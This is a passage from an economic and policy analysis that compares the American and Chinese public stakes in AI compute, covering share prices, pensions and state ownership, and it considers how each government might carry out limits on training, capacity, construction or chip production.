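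The build-out also supports economic growth. Spending of $760 billion is about 2.4% of America's annual output of roughly $32 trillion. The NDRC's forecast for China, 800 billion yuan a year, is about 0.6% of Chinese output. The comparison overstates the American effect somewhat, because the cloud companies also build abroad and import many of their chips. But a sudden halt would probably do more short-term damage to the American economy than to China's.

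Share prices create the largest exposure. Jernite and colleagues estimate that companies with major interests in AI made up about 38% of the value of American equity in June 2026, compared with about 23% in China. Both figures include a few large unlisted companies. A 20% fall in the value of these companies would have very different effects:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all listed shares | about $78.5 trillion | about $10.5 trillion |
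| AI-linked share | 38% | 23% |
| Loss from a 20% fall | about $6 trillion | about $0.5 trillion |
| Loss compared with annual output | about 19% | about 2% |

Shareholders would bear these losses, and many of them live abroad. The estimate also counts the whole value of companies such as Apple, which makes most of its profit from other things. Some cloud companies might gain from a freeze on building, because they could charge more for existing capacity and spend less on chips.

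Governments would bear part of the loss through pensions. American state and local pension funds hold roughly $6 trillion. If 30% of that is in American shares, and 36% of those shares are in AI-linked companies, about the same as in the listed market, a 20% fall in AI-linked shares would cost the funds about $130 billion. States and cities have promised their employees fixed pensions, so they might have to raise contributions. China's national social security fund also owns shares but is much smaller.

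European governments have similar exposure through investments in American companies. Norway is an extreme case, because its state investment fund owned about 1.3% of Nvidia in mid-2025. That stake was worth around $50 billion, more than the US government's Intel shares were worth a year later.

### Whether China is more entangled

China's government is more involved in compute as an owner, through its telecom operators and city-owned companies. The American government owns few AI data centres apart from some research supercomputers, and its tax relief covers a small percentage of what companies spend.

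If entanglement means how much the public could lose, the United States is probably more entangled than China. The Chinese state's interest in AI chips now in use is very roughly 320 billion yuan, or $47 billion. That is close to the value of the US government's Intel shares alone, and the American public is also exposed through tax revenue, pensions and growth. Including China's state banks, which could lose money if many data-centre owners defaulted, would raise the Chinese estimate considerably. But Chinese losses would still have to be many times larger to match even part of the possible fall in American share prices.

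The difference in ownership matters more for how a government could respond to losses. Beijing can spread losses among its own firms and cities, but an American president who wanted to do the same would face companies that can sue and voters whose retirement savings have fallen. The American system therefore gives private owners more ways to block a limit, while the Chinese one leaves more of the decision to leaders, who may have other reasons to refuse one.

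Local governments in both China and the United States compete for data centres and often hide the cost. Chinese cities do this by offering cheap land, while Hong reports that at least 14 American states do not publish the revenue they lose to data-centre tax relief. Both central governments hold shares in a national chipmaker and treat domestic chip production as a matter of security. Martin Chorzempa, writing in DigiChina, finds that both countries' AI plans aim to speed up development and describe AI as a strategic contest. In his view, the plans differ most over the role of the state, since the American plan relies mainly on removing regulations.

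Overbuilding is a risk in both China and the United States. Semafor's *China's $300 billion plan to build more data centers* (2026) cites an expert who regards China's underused centres as a warning to the United States. If the United States overbuilt, private investors would be hurt first.

### How the differences would affect each limit

A low training threshold would mainly threaten the value of AI labs, in which neither government owns much. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined valuation of about $1.8 trillion in June 2026, and both are preparing to sell shares to the public. Once they do, pension funds and ordinary savers will probably own more of them. American resistance to a threshold could therefore grow over time, particularly if Washington also accepted OpenAI's offer. In China, the state-linked investors in DeepSeek have too little at stake for their shares to determine whether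 the government accepts a threshold.

Private ownership of American data centres would complicate inspections more than it would complicate the threshold itself, because inspectors would have to enter private property and look at commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent. To implement it, Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets international inspectors visit private American chemical plants, with a search warrant if the owner refuses. Chinese negotiators could ask for something similar, and American negotiators would want equal access to state-owned sites in China.

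A cap on total capacity would require each government to decide who may run how many chips. Beijing could take allowances from state operators or idle municipal centres and give them to its best AI companies. Washington might auction allowances instead, which would raise public revenue and favour the richest companies. Owners would probably sue for compensation if Washington forced them to shut down chips they already had. American courts generally require payment when the government takes property, but are less likely to do so when it only restricts how owners use their property. A cap at present levels would avoid many of these claims.

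A halt to new construction would cause the greatest immediate disruption in the United States because private spending is so high. Nvidia has committed $390 billion to its suppliers, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer. A sudden halt could leave it obliged to pay for parts it could not sell, so it would lobby hard for a gradual one. Local politics might be more favourable to a halt in the United States than in China, since some states are already withdrawing their support, voters dislike higher electricity bills, and Chinese local officials face less pressure from voters.

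The two governments' financial interests are most alike in chip production. A limit on production would reduce the value of Washington's Intel shares and of the Big Fund's investments. The effect on Intel might be smaller if the limit covered only AI accelerators, because Intel mostly makes other processors. Neither government could settle such a limit without third parties, because TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, so European governments would have more influence over a production limit than their data centres alone would give them.
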